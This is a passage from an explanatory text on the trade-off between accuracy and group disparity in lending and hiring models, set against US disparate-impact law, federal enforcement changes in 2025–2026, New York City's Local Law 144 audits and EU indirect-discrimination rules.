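| Exchange rate | t = 0.1 | 10 points | 8 |
| Limit | 5 points | 5 points | 20 |
| Tolerated loss | 10 wrong decisions | 9.2 points | 10 |

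Stating an exchange rate lets a firm treat all its products alike and gives critics a number to dispute. A firm that has never stated one still reveals something about its weight when it picks a rule. For example, a lender that knowingly chooses the middle rule is acting as if t were between 0.08 and 0.24. Comparing such ranges can show that two departments are inconsistent, but it doesn't justify either department's choice.

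A limit on discrimination suits a regulator who wants to promise the groups something definite, but the accuracy lost depends on the population, and whoever sets the limit may not know how large that loss will be. Setting a tolerated loss of accuracy protects the quality of the decisions but may achieve little for the disadvantaged group. For example, if the lender is not allowed to use group membership and its features give information only about the repayment class, ten extra wrong decisions narrow the gap by just 1.2 points.

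The fourth way is to set no number in advance and show the whole curve to the people accountable for the decision, such as a company's board or an elected council. They can then compare actual options, including who bears the errors, instead of an abstract rate. The result depends heavily on who takes part, and the 42 good borrowers in group A who would lose their loans are unlikely to be included. The analyst also has some influence, since leaving the middle rule off the list would make the choice look like all or nothing. The people who choose should therefore record both the point they picked and their reasons.

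### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US discrimination law combines several of these methods. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including practices that have a *disparate impact*, meaning they unintentionally harm one group disproportionately. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to FindLaw, Black workers at a power plant challenged a requirement to have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests, neither of which measured the ability to learn a particular job.

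The summary at the head of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, decided in 2009, sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer may defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

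Suppose the 1,000 applicants want jobs instead of loans, and the probabilities are their chances of doing the job well.

The four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) is a first screen, and the employer's ratio of 0.67 fails it. To pass, the employer would have to hire 32 of group B's 40 applicants at 0.4, which would add 6.4 wrong decisions per 1,000. Passing would not entirely protect the employer, because smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are significant both statistically and in practice. Larger differences may not count if they are based on only a few people. According to the agencies' *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, a process with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer has validated it or can justify it another way.

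In the second step, higher accuracy may not be enough to justify a cut-off. The Third Circuit's 1999 decision in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* concerned the cut-off score on a hiring exam. A U.S. District Court later applied the *Lanning* standard to a test for state troopers, asking whether the cut-off scores measured "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". Under that standard, an employer must show that people below the cut-off lack the minimum qualifications, not merely that a cut-off of 0.5 produces the fewest mistakes. Other courts have been more lenient, and scholars complain that judges apply business necessity inconsistently.

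### Searching for an alternative on the curve

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) relate the three steps to the trade-off curve. In the first step, the plaintiff's evidence establishes the size of the model's gap. In the second, the employer's evidence establishes how well the model performs. In the third, the plaintiff has to show that the employer could, without undue hardship, have found a model with a smaller gap and equal performance. Cen and colleagues consider this more flexible than a fixed limit because a court can weigh the reasons for a gap as well as its size.

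If an alternative must be exactly as accurate, an employer whose rule is on the curve always wins at the third step. The original rule has a gap of 20 points, but every rule with a smaller gap makes more mistakes. On this strict reading, the gap matters only in choosing between equally accurate rules. However, the alternative only has to serve the employer's "legitimate needs", and eight more mistakes per 1,000 applicants might be compatible with those. The statute doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer can be required to give up, so a judge who accepts or rejects the middle rule is in effect setting that limit.

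Whether an alternative exists also depends on which rules the search includes. Wilms and Heitz note that most published curves cover only one family of models, such as neural networks, so they can't show that no better rule exists outside it. Their curve covers every rule that uses the same features. An employer whose model is on this curve therefore has strong evidence that no equally accurate rule using those features has a smaller gap. That defense is weaker if the model is far below the curve, but a plaintiff still needs an alternative that is *available*, and nobody may know the probabilities well enough to build a rule that reaches the curve.

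### An audit with small models

Plaintiffs rarely have the computing power to train a rival to a large commercial model, and courts often let the developer keep its model and data secret. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the large model's curve from small ones:

1. Train small models on a sample of the data with different penalties on the gap, and plot the loss and gap of each. (The loss here is a measure of prediction error that penalises confident mistakes most.)
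2. Fit a formula with seven constants to the lower edge of the points.
3. Put the contested model's size and the amount of its training data into the formula, which then gives the curve for models of that scale.

This works if a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. They prove this for a formula that bounds the curve under certain assumptions. There are seven constants to fit, so as few as seven small models could be enough. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

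To test the formula, they generated 10,000 artificial people with 20 features each. The theory assumes that features carry no information about the group, so they used two of the features to define the group in order to violate this assumption. In the main example, a fifth of the people belonged to one group. They trained models with 100 penalty weights, three times each, and repeated this for several model sizes. One set of constants fitted the curves for all sizes well, though not perfectly.

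This is encouraging evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't yet test the audit a plaintiff would carry out. The experiments used about 300 training runs per size, far more than seven, and a fixed amount of data, all of it artificial. Cen and colleagues also found that different sets of constants could fit the same points. Two such sets might give similar predictions for small models but different predictions for a large one.

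They describe the method as conservative because the best models a plaintiff finds are probably not the best possible. That is a good reason to trust the curve for small models, but extrapolating to a large one could err in either direction. They also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a fitted curve that lies below all the observed points, which would make the contested model look further from the best attainable.

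The audit measures the gap in average predictions, which can be small even when the gap in yes/no decisions is large. A plaintiff who objects to an employer's decisions would need to check those separately. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts may require the alternative itself rather than proof that one exists. Even then, the result could support a request to examine the employer's model.

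### Legal limits on group-specific cut-offs

The best rules for narrowing the gap use a different cut-off for each group, but since 1991 the U.S. Code has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. After Congress passed the ban, the US Department of Labor announced the end of "race norming", its practice of adjusting aptitude test scores by race.

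The ban greatly changes which alternatives a plaintiff can propose. Suppose a second employer has the same applicants but a worse model, with an accuracy of 0.792 and a gap of 20 points. A group-aware rule could be just as accurate with a gap of 5 points, but it would hire people from group B at 0.4 while rejecting some from group A at 0.7. If the rule uses only the four classes and not the group, the smallest gap at that accuracy is about 17.7 points, so the gap can lawfully fall by only about 2 points instead of 15. Some hiring models may not count as a "test", but an employer would take a considerable risk by assuming that its own does not.

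*Ricci v. DeStefano* adds a further obstacle. New Haven had discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because of the racial pattern in who passed. The Supreme Court held that before taking such a step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Cen and colleagues note that the ruling and the risk of reverse-discrimination suits may discourage employers from looking for less discriminatory alternatives.

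Employers can still change the features, improve the predictions, or compare several group-blind models before adopting one. But these methods differ less from group-specific cut-offs than they seem to, because a group-blind model can use proxies to approximate separate cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should also treat such a model as discriminatory, and leave the answer to further research.

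The ban on separate cut-offs covers employment, not loans, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex. An ordinary lender with cut-offs of 0.7 for men and 0.2 for women would probably break the law. Special credit programmes for underserved communities have been an exception. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, withdrew its 2020 guidance on setting up these programmes, calling it outdated after changes to the bureau's rules.

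### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) lists the main instructions. Agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and review pending cases and consent judgments that rely on them. The Attorney General must repeal or amend such rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes.

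Many agencies have since acted:

- **Transport:** In June 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- **Education:** The Education Department followed in July. It will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
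- **Health:** The Department of Health and Human Services also removed disparate impact in a 2026 final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.
- **Consumer protection:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
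- **Employment:** In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The four-fifths rule itself may also be rescinded. The Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) was still in the federal code in mid-June 2026, but the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC is also trying to end large employers' annual reports on the demographics of their workforce, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without them, outsiders would find disparities harder to detect.

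The FTC argues that disparate-impact liability exceeds its authority and effectively forces companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The mathematics supports the claim about race in some cases. An employer whose model is already on the group-blind curve can't narrow its gap without losing accuracy, and it loses the least by using the group. The claim is weaker for the second employer above, which could reduce its gap by about two points with no loss of accuracy, using a rule that doesn't take group as an input. A critic could reply that choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups is itself a decision based on race. Courts would then have to decide whether that differs from treating individual applicants differently because of their race.

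### Claims that remain

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and disparate impact is written into Title VII, so workers and job applicants can still sue employers after filing a charge with the EEOC. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. When an agency rescinds those regulations, people lose the main federal way to bring such complaints.

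The rules for lending are unsettled. The CFPB has eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. At least two such suits have been filed, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

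Plaintiffs can also sue under state law, but that option may narrow too. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the executive order directs the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish these *impact ratios*, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 may continue to use its tool. The published figures don't include accuracy, so readers can't tell how many more wrong decisions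 a smaller gap would mean.

### The European Union

EU law places more of the burden on the organisation that makes the decisions. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment and publicly available goods and services, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is *indirect discrimination* unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". The directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case.

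Under EU law, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. A lender would therefore have to explain why it couldn't achieve its aim with a smaller gap, whereas in the third step of a US employment case the plaintiff has to identify an alternative with a smaller gap. This difference matters because the lender has the model and the data needed to estimate the trade-off curve. EU law also makes group-specific cut-offs hard to use, because a separate cut-off for an ethnic group would ordinarily be direct discrimination. The directive has no general defence for direct discrimination, but it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin.
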